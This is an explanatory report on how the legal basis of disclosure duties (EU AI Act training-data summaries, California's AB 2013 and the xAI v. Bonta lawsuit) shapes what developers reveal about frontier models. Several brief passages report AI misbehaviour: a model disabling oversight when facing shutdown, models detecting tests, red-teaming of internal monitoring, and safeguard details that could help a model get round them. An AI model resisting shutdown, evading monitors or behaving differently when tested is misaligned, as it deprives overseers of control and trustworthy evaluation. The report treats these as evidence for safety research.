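# How the legal basis of AI disclosure duties shapes what is disclosed about frontier models

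## What a disclosure duty consists of, and what safety researchers need to know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, whereas older systems each did a single job. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in two stages: pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a very large body of data, and post-training, which refines its skills and behaviour. Statutes usually define frontier models by the computing power used in training. In the United States and the European Union, developers must disclose facts about these models under several unrelated bodies of law, most of which legislators wrote for purposes other than AI safety.

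Much of what outsiders know about a model's risks comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, or how it behaves, on a particular kind of task. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which score the model on a fixed set of problems. In red-teaming, people or automated systems look for ways to make the model misbehave. The developer usually publishes a system card at release, which reports the tests it ran and the risks it knows of.

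The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models can increasingly tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. It adds that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low. A test score is therefore worth little unless the reader also knows how hard the testers tried and what tools and access they had.

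Outsiders can query a released model, but they cannot see its training data, the company's incident logs or the models that only employees use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study prepared at the governor's request, concludes that developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. It compares their position with that of the tobacco companies, which publicly stressed doubt about the harm of smoking even though their own research had confirmed it. Litigation brought that evidence to light decades later.

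Voluntary disclosure has not closed this gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall may come from revised indicators and newly added companies, but Meta's drop of 29 points and Mistral's of 37 are hard to attribute to those changes alone. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that documented AI incidents increased over the same period.

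Developers set their own terms for what they publish. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish information about testing and safeguards for major deployments, but the framework lets it redact or summarise that information to protect "intellectual property or safety".

### The elements of a duty

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give information to someone, such as the requirement to put a nutrition label on a box of cereal. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, traces the modern American label to a 1990 law, which Congress passed after scientists had confirmed that unhealthy eating contributed to millions of deaths from heart disease and cancer. The labeling requirement, like any disclosure duty, has six elements.

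The trigger is the event that makes the duty apply, which here is putting a packaged food on sale. The 1990 law exempted restaurants and fast-food outlets, where Americans spent about half of their food budgets, so selling a burger triggered no duty, however much fat it contained. The subject matter is what the company must report on, in this case fat, sugar and other nutrients, but not factory hygiene. The addressee is the person or body entitled to the information, in this case the shopper. As for the level of detail, every manufacturer gives amounts per serving in one standard format, so shoppers can compare products quickly.

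Confidentiality rules determine what the company may withhold and what the recipient may pass on. A food label is public, but the recipe can remain a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes steps to protect. The last element is the sanction, the penalty for failing to disclose or for disclosing something false. For example, a US court can order the seizure of mislabelled food.

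Trade secrecy can limit a disclosure duty even when the duty's purpose is safety. American employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, and Fung and colleagues reproduce the sheet for a Teflon product. Two of the four ingredients it lists have an entry number from New Jersey's trade secret registry in place of a standard chemical number.

Their list of design features is slightly different: a purpose, a specified discloser, a scope, a format and an enforcement mechanism. It doesn't list the addressee or confidentiality separately, presumably because every policy they studied requires disclosure to the public, and they found that legislators seldom define the intended users more closely. AI developers often have to disclose to a regulator instead. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of an EU training course, explains how this works under the General Data Protection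 Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. An authority can demand "any information it requires for the performance of its tasks", and its staff owe a duty of secrecy even after they leave the job. A company that fails to keep or hand over the necessary records risks a sanction for that alone.

Sources disagree about which recipients of disclosure matter most. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, argues that enforcement of EU technology law depends on what oversight bodies can see, because individuals' information rights are too weak to secure it on their own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would often prioritize public disclosure, because journalists, academics and citizens are frequently the first to notice a harm. These positions are partly compatible because they concern different tasks. An authority enforcing a known rule needs detailed information,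 while finding unknown problems requires many readers, including safety researchers, who find many of them.

### Five bodies of law and the people they protect

Copyright protects authors, publishers and other owners of creative works against unlicensed copying. They want to know whether a developer trained its model on their works, and whether it had permission. That interest is why the EU requires a public summary of training content.

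Data protection law serves the people whom the data describe. A person may ask what data an organisation holds about them, why it holds the data and what the consequences may be. This right does not concern the model's more general dangers.

Consumer protection law protects buyers, typically from deception. A case usually depends on whether the company's statements to its customers matched the facts, so the law can be hard to apply to a risk the company said nothing about.

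Product safety law protects anyone a product might injure, including bystanders. The regulator wants evidence that the product is safe enough to sell. This body of law is the closest to safety researchers' concerns, and the EU's rules for the most capable models follow much of its structure. However, its duties usually begin when a company places a product on the market, which makes them hard to apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

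Securities law protects investors, so a company that sells shares to the public must disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. A grave risk to other people counts as material mainly because it could cost the company money through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

A few recent statutes, such as California's SB 53, have AI safety as their purpose. They are a useful comparison because, if the legal basis matters as much as it seems to, they should lead to disclosure of more of the information safety researchers want than laws with other purposes do.

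These interests overlap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that how a developer obtained its data bears on competition, safety and security as well as copyright. A record that shows a publisher where its books went might also show a security researcher where an attacker could have planted poisoned data.

### Six safety questions

Safety researchers and evaluators want to know whether a model could cause serious harm and whether its developer could prevent it. Six questions cover most of what they need to know. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists specific disclosures about internal deployment (a developer's use of a model within the company), and some of the sample answers here draw on that list.

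1. What can the model do that is dangerous? A useful answer would give the result of an uplift study, which compares people working with the model against people who have only the internet. It might report how many more novices completed a difficult laboratory task with the model's help.

2. How does it tend to behave? OpenAI's system card for o1, a model from 2024, gave a usable figure: in a test where o1 believed that it faced shutdown for acting on its goal, and that someone was monitoring it, it tried to disable the oversight 5% of the time. An evaluator would also want to know whether the model suspected a test.

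3. How was it trained? One helpful fact would be how many benchmark problems were already in the training data, since a model that has seen the exam will score too well. Wan and colleagues found no company that disclosed this adequately.

4. What safeguards does it have, and how did the developer test them? A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues recount. A good answer would describe such an exercise and state how many of the holes the company has since closed.

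5. How does the company use it internally? Here the telling numbers are the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how long the model works with nobody steering it: minutes, hours or days.

6. What has gone wrong? The answer should be a dated account of each serious incident, with what the model did, what it had access to, how long the staff took to notice and what they changed afterwards. A count of incidents is much less use, because a company that looks harder will find more.

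Developers can't reasonably be expected to answer all six questions fully in public. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a model with aims of its own, to get round them, and that figures on computing power could alert competitors to a new training run. They propose publishing a high-level summary and giving the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence. Who receives the information then matters as much as what it contains, because a developer could answer a question well and still leave independent researchers uninformed.

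### Information made for someone else's decision

Fung and colleagues use a loop they call the action cycle to explain why disclosure policies succeed or fail. Users notice the new information, understand it and change their choices. The disclosers notice these changes and improve what they sell. The cycle works only if the information is worth having, arrives when and where people make the decision, and is in a form they can understand.

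Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all these conditions. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window, where diners can see it as they decide whether to go in. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. The chemical data sheets do badly by comparison. In one study, workers could understand only about 60% of the contents.

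A restaurant's hygiene grade is useful partly because it leaves out detail. An inspector applies a hundred criteria, from food temperature to rodent droppings, and the diner gets one letter. A doctor tracing an outbreak would need the full inspection results, which remain available. A disclosure document written to help an investor or a novelist make a decision may have no such detailed results available behind it, and its drafters had little reason to include what an evaluator would look for.

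Still, a disclosure can have an effect through people other than its most obvious readers. Few mortgage applicants consult the lending data that American banks must publish, but community groups, economists and regulators have used it to find racial discrimination and press the banks to change. They could do so because the banks had to break the figures down by race, gender, income and census tract. Safety researchers might make similar use of a filing meant for shareholders if it were detailed enough.

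This report tests the claim that the legal basis of a duty both narrows and distorts what developers disclose. It narrows disclosure when a document omits a fact that one of the six questions calls for, because the fact does not matter to the person the law protects. It distorts disclosure when the document's statements make a risk look larger or smaller than it is, even if every statement is true.

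American pollution reporting shows how an omission in required disclosures can lead people to misread them. Factories must report their toxic releases in pounds, but the law does not require them to describe how poisonous each chemical is or who is exposed to it. Journalists treated the pounds as a ranking of danger to health and ran headlines about the "worst" polluters. This encouraged companies to manage the weight of their emissions, although toxicity and exposure are better guides to harm. Fung and colleagues fairly class the episode as a misinterpretation by users, but the omission made the mistake easy.

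Narrowing is easier to establish than distortion, because anyone can compare a document with the six questions and see what is missing. Showing distortion requires an independent measure of the risk, which often doesn't exist for frontier models.

A rival explanation is that developers disclose what they choose to and the legal basis makes little difference. Wan and colleagues (2025) gave companies transparency scores ranging from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, and attributed the spread to the priority each company gives to transparency rather than to industry-wide pressures. Their index counts all public information, including voluntary disclosure, so it cannot show what effect a binding duty has. A better test is to hold the developer or the law fixed. If one developer reports different facts about the same model under different laws, and its competitors leave out the same facts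 under the same law, that is good evidence that the legal basis matters. If a developer withholds the same facts everywhere, trade secrecy or company policy is the more likely cause.

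## Copyright: the EU's public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty applies to small open-source projects as well as frontier developers. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

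According to Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to exercise and enforce their rights. Under the same recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and it must take account of trade secrets.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025, lists several groups besides copyright holders who might benefit from the summaries. They include people whose personal data a developer used, companies that build on the model, and academics who want to study the "potential risks and harms associated with the data", who could include safety researchers. However, the Commission required developers to give specifics "only where it is necessary to enable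 the exercise of rights" under EU law. A publisher can sue a developer that copied its books, but a researcher has no comparable claim to particular facts about a model.

### The template, field by field

Two summaries from the summer of 2026 show how large developers answer the template's questions: Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The template begins with the names of the developer and the model and the date the model went on the market.

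The developer next reports the types and amounts of data. For text, it ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. (A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word.) The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the top box, which both Anthropic and OpenAI ticked, has no upper limit. The developer also gives a general description of the content, the languages and the latest date of collection, but it does not have to disclose the exact mix of sources. Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own blueprint for the template, wanted precise figures for size and composition. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for settling for broad ranges. An exact token count would help an evaluator estimate how much computing power went into the model, but it would matter little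 to a novelist, because it does not show whether a particular novel is in the data.

Public datasets are those that anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type that it used. It may describe the rest in general terms. Anthropic and OpenAI each name only one, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

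The template requires much less about licensed data. The developer only has to state whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for what type of data. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know the details because they are parties to the contracts. Nobody else learns whether the licensed material was news, stock photography or a scientific publisher's archive. Anthropic answered yes, for text and images. OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no, added a box marked "Other", and wrote of "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. Developers must name other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, only if their use is already public knowledge.

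The most detailed questions concern crawling, the use of programs called crawlers to visit websites and copy their pages. This is how a developer is most likely to copy a work without its owner knowing. The developer must name its crawlers, give the dates of collection, and describe how the crawlers treat paywalls and robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should leave alone. It must also list the top 10% of domain names (such as example.com) by amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the 10% could apply to each type of data separately or to all of it together, and that such vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less. Owners of sites outside the top 10% can ask the developer whether it used their content, but the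 Commission only recommends that the developer answer.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names any sites. Anthropic lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and maths sites, and says the sites include .com, .org and .net domains. OpenAI's categories include patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". OpenAI says its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but doesn't explain who collected the early material.

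The developer must then state whether it trained the model on its users' data and, if so, which of its services the data came from. For synthetic data, which is data generated by another AI model, it must name that model if it is on the market and describe it if not. This guards against a developer training one model on pirated novels and a second on the first model's output, without ever reporting the novels. The last category covers all other data, such as scanned books and examples that people wrote for training.

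OpenAI named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. Anthropic named no models, but it disclosed that some of its synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market, and that its training data may include material from employees' use of "internal-only model versions". Safety researchers would want to know both facts because they bear on how the company uses its models internally, but they came out almost by accident, in fields meant to protect authors and users. Anthropic gave no amounts and did not identify the models, so readers cannot tell how much unreleased models contributed to the released one.

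The final part of the form covers how the developer processed the data. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and the developer must describe how it respects these opt-outs. It must also describe in general terms how it kept out illegal content, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and material that infringes copyright. The field on illegal content does not cover other choices about which data to use, such as those meant to make the model more capable. Anthropic's whole answer is one sentence, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". OpenAI listed methods it "may" use, such as keyword rules and classifiers (models that sort content into categories).

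### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into a checklist of 242 metrics, such as whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave contact details. An evaluator awards full, half or no marks on each metric and weights the result by importance. The marks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency score. Those for accessibility and comprehension produce a usefulness score, which is meant to show whether people could use the summary to defend their rights.

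The team looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. By January 2026 it had found five documents. Four were proper summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. The fifth was a Microsoft file for the model Phi-4, which resembled the template but was not labelled as the required summary. It scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. In answer to a question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The summary for the Swiss model, Apertus, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness.

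The duty applied to new models from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a short account of its data in the model's general documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises this case, among others. In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a summary.

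Publication sped up as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, including several from the largest developers. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* website listed 80, of which the lab had graded 64. Gemini 3 Pro now has a summary too. The duty had not changed, so the prospect of fines probably explains the faster publication.

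| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |

The website also has a preliminary list of 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these may not need their own summary, because a developer can use one summary for several models if the content would be identical.

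AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the mediocre grades. No developer named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, although its dated releases have different contents. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, so website owners cannot block them. The evaluators found some summaries only by following several links or by coming across the right page by chance.

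A developer can get a high grade for filling in the form well even if the form reveals little about the model. In the January study, Bria AI got a B+ and an A for a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The section scores in AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) are a clearer example. Anthropic's best transparency score, 90%, was for data processing, the section with the one-sentence answer about filtering. Its section on private datasets scored 100% for usefulness, although it describes their content only as covering "diverse domains and content types".

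The grades may not measure usefulness to rightsholders very well either. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they did not involve rightsholders or other intended readers in designing the scores, and advise the AI Office to test the template's fields with these readers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by a group of researchers at Stanford, similarly finds that the designers of data transparency policies in general have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

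The AI Office has begun to check compliance. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these included companies that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the summary duty itself is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

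The AI Office does not check the accuracy of summaries against the training data work by work. It can still demand missing summaries and the domain names that the template clearly requires, but it would have to revise the template to obtain anything more.

### A biosecurity researcher's question

Suppose a biosecurity researcher wants to know whether a developer trained its model on hazardous virology, such as papers on how to make a virus spread more easily, or filtered such papers out first. The answer affects how to test the model. If the model was trained on them, the researcher should look harder for dangerous knowledge that it does not readily show. If the developer removed them, the researcher would want to know how thoroughly, since the filtering is itself a safeguard.

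The content descriptions help a little, since OpenAI reports that its crawled material includes scientific and technical content, which makes some virology likely. The list of public datasets would help more if it were complete, because the researcher could download a dataset and search it for particular papers. However, a specialised virology collection would fall far below the size at which a developer has to name it. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the 3% threshold would be 300 billion tokens, while a hundred thousand papers of 10,000 tokens each would total 1 billion. Even with Common Crawl, which both developers name, the researcher would need to know which version the developer used, and the archive would still include any text the developer filtered out before training.

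Domain names would probably be the most useful part of a properly completed summary. A large repository of biology papers might well be in the top 10% of domains, and its listing would show that the developer had trained on at least some of its content, but not which papers. The licensing field does not help, because a developer that has licensed a virology publisher's entire archive need only report that it has licensed text.

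The template's field on illegal content covers only material that is illegal under EU law, so it does not cover the filtering of lawful material. Most published virology is lawful, even though some of it might be useful to someone planning an attack. Leaving it out is a choice about what the model should be able to do, and the template exempts data selection. The Commission also states that the template is meant to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The legal basis narrows disclosure here, because rightsholders do not need to know how a developer filtered out lawful virology.

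The information OpenAI volunteered could also mislead readers. OpenAI wrote several times that it had filtered the data for "quality and safety", but did not define safety. The filter might remove instructions for growing pathogens, or only pornography and abuse. A hurried reader could take the phrase as an assurance about biological weapons, though there is no sign that anyone has.

### Summaries as evidence for a lawsuit

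Developers leave out domain names even though the template requires them. One likely reason is that the summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, and they would be enforcing them against the developers. A company that lists a newspaper's domain gives the newspaper's lawyers useful evidence for a claim. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, writes that copyright litigation has given developers an incentive to be opaque about their datasets.

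The summaries are consistent with this. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab reported that none of them mentioned any data source that was then the subject of a lawsuit over AI training. Anthropic's summary does not mention Reddit, for example, which sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. But the evaluators found no information about any scraped domains in that summary, so the absence of Reddit proves little. Trade secrecy would also explain such omissions, since a list of a developer's best sources could help its competitors. And fear of copyright suits does not explain some of the other gaps. For instance, Anthropic did not name the models that generated its synthetic data, but OpenAI did, even though it has at least as much to fear from authors and newspapers.

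Lawsuits have also forced companies to disclose facts that no summary contains. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in a federal court in California. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, reached discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, this evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, at least five million of them from a site called Library Genesis. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works, and authors could look up their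 titles in an online list.

The summary for Claude Opus 5 contains only one sentence about printed books: "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts." The ruling concerned earlier models, so the two accounts may not describe the same books. Still, they show that a court can make a developer disclose much more than the template requires. The settlement also includes a list of individual works, which the Commission decided not to require in the template.

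Discovery makes only some of this evidence public. Parties to such cases usually exchange documents under a protective order, which forbids them to share what the other side marks as confidential. In the suits against OpenAI, this material includes users' ChatGPT conversations. The public sees what the parties file and what the judge quotes, sometimes with passages blacked out. Anthropic settled, so there was no trial that might have made more of the evidence public, and outsiders cannot tell how much remains sealed.

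Discovery is also limited to what is relevant to the claim. The authors' lawyers needed to know which books Anthropic had copied, where it got them and what it did with the copies. They had little reason to ask whether the company had removed dangerous biology from its training data. A copyright lawsuit can therefore produce far more detail than a public summary without answering the biosecurity researcher's question.

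### What went in, and why

Orr objects on more basic grounds to both the EU duty and AB 2013, a California law on training data. He argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why developers included it, and that accountability depends on those reasons. Developers assemble datasets by trial and error, then document the process as if it had been orderly, which hides the points where they could have chosen differently. Web crawlers are one of his examples. Outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI decide which pages to collect first, although research on crawling has found that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr argues that more detailed lists would not fix this.

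A rightsholder could reply that the list is all they need. A photographer deciding whether to sue or ask for a licence fee first needs to know whether the developer copied the photographs, not why. This is a good defence of the EU template on its own terms, though the reasons for copying sometimes matter in copyright law too. Alsup's decision in *Bartz* depended partly on why Anthropic had made each copy.

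Orr's objection is stronger when the reader is a safety researcher. To judge whether a developer filtered out hazardous virology, the researcher needs to know what the developer counted as hazardous, how it searched for such material, and how much useful biology it was willing to lose. Even a complete list of sources would not include these decisions. But Orr seems too pessimistic about lists, since a researcher who knows exactly which public datasets a developer used can examine them without relying on the developer's account of its reasons.

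The existing form ends with an optional field for other information about data processing, where a developer could explain how it filtered for dangerous content. Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" there, and OpenAI wrote "N/A".

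## Training data as consumer information: California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California also makes AI developers publish a description of their training data, but it defends the law, AB 2013, as a way to inform consumers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the requirement three days before it took effect on 1 January 2026. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, also matters for AI safety laws, because it concerns how much the US Constitution lets a state make a company publish about itself.

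### Twelve topics and an undefined summary

Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, whether free or paid, must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The law has no size threshold, and it also covers anyone who substantially modifies another developer's system. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is to protect security or operate aircraft, and national security systems that serve only the federal government.

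The summary must address twelve topics. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the list from a court order. Four topics describe the data: its sources or owners, how it serves the system's purpose, the number of data points (which can be given as a range), and their types. Another four concern rights and privacy: whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it contains personal information, and whether it contains aggregate consumer information. The last four concern the data's history: any cleaning or processing and its purpose, when the developer collected the data, when it first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

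On paper, AB 2013 offers the biosecurity researcher of the previous section more than the EU template does. A developer must say whether it cleaned the data and why, even if the material it removed was lawful. It must also explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, which partly addresses Orr's complaint that such laws require developers to disclose what is in a dataset but not why it is there. However, AB 2013 never defines "high-level summary", so a developer might comply by writing that it removed papers on making viruses more contagious, or only that it filtered the data for safety.

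The law, which the governor signed in September 2024, applies to systems released since 1 January 2022. It contains no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. In January 2026, Sokhansanj pointed out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement, so developers had to decide for themselves how much detail was enough.

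The companies chose to disclose very little. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together, in broad groups: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's document uses similarly broad groups. Sokhansanj calls Anthropic's summary high-level and general too, though less so than OpenAI's. In a court filing, xAI described its posting as a "high-level, limited disclosure" that reveals no trade secrets.

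OpenAI's California page says that the company began collecting data around 2018, whereas its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra says that the crawled data goes back to about March 2013. Both can be true, because a company can train on web pages that somebody else archived years earlier. But a reader who saw only the short answer on the California page could easily think that the data starts around 2018.

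### The lawsuit and the vagueness claim

xAI asked a federal district court in California for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, a company must show, among other things, that it is likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

The state had argued that xAI had no standing to sue because it did not face a real enough threat of harm. Bernal disagreed. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, xAI had posted a limited summary, plainly did not want to reveal more, and could not get the state to promise not to enforce the law.

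One of xAI's claims was that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said a developer could never know when it had complied because the law's list of topics is not exhaustive. Bernal observed that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint, and he held that an incomplete list still gives fair warning. He left open whether "training" and "development" data mean the same thing.

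xAI has a point about the summary itself, though. The list tells a developer which topics to cover but not how much to say about each, and Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone".

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide makers, that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says that AB 2013 would take its trade secrets without compensation.

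xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) illustrates the value of such secrets with legal data. Most developers might train a model on the websites of federal and state courts. One that also found good material in a less obvious place, such as the legal site Justia, would have a better model until its rivals learned where to look. xAI claims the same protection for the size of its datasets and for its cleaning methods, which would show competitors what it thinks is worth keeping. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets that they need.

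In its motion, xAI offers two theories of how the law takes its property. The first is a per se taking, in which the government seizes property outright, whatever its reasons. xAI argues that a trade secret consists of the power to exclude others, so publication destroys all of it. The second is a regulatory taking, for which a court weighs several factors, including whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information confidential.

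Bernal found that xAI had not identified a secret, so he did not have to choose between them. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, so the claim might succeed later if xAI gave specifics.

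The claim looks strongest for xAI's older models. The company released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, before AB 2013 became law, and Sokhansanj thinks the law's application to earlier models could help xAI. California replied that xAI should have expected closer regulation even though generative AI was new. If that argument were enough to defeat a claim, hardly any company in a new industry could rely on secrecy.

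OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without apparent difficulty. If the attorney general accepts those summaries, Sokhansanj argues, xAI would have to show why its own would reveal more. This gives the state a reason to say that its law requires little. On appeal, its lawyers have argued that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not named a secret it would have to publish. That is a sound defence against the takings claim, but it would make it awkward for the state to demand more detail later.

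### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. A law that makes a company publish something about its product compels speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three tests courts use to judge such laws.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say. Under this test, which few laws pass, the government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

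Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under the *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 Supreme Court case, courts ask whether the government has a substantial interest, whether the law directly advances that interest, and whether the law goes further than necessary. Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny.

*Zauderer* (1985) set the easiest test for a government to pass. Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that a client who lost might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed this because a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

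Courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. Some apply it to most factual statements about products, while some judges would confine it to correcting misleading advertisements. The test's requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" is also hard to apply. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

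The test a court applies also depends on who receives the disclosure. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), drug companies challenged an Oregon law that requires them to report to the state how they set and justify certain prices. The Ninth Circuit distinguished between making a company speak directly to the public and making it report to the government. A requirement to speak directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech counts as commercial.

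The judges upheld Oregon's law by two votes to one and broadened what counts as commercial speech. They treated a company's report to a state agency as commercial, even though it does not advertise anything, because it contained economic information about particular drugs on the market. They then applied the *Central Hudson* test.

### A law for shoppers

AB 2013 makes developers address the public on their own websites, so Bernal began with strict scrutiny and then asked whether the summaries were commercial speech. He concluded that they probably were, because they help people compare AI models before choosing one. If the summaries had some other purpose, the law would probably have to survive strict scrutiny, which is why California defends it as help for consumers. The state's appeal brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026),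 calls information that helps consumers choose a model "classic commercial speech".

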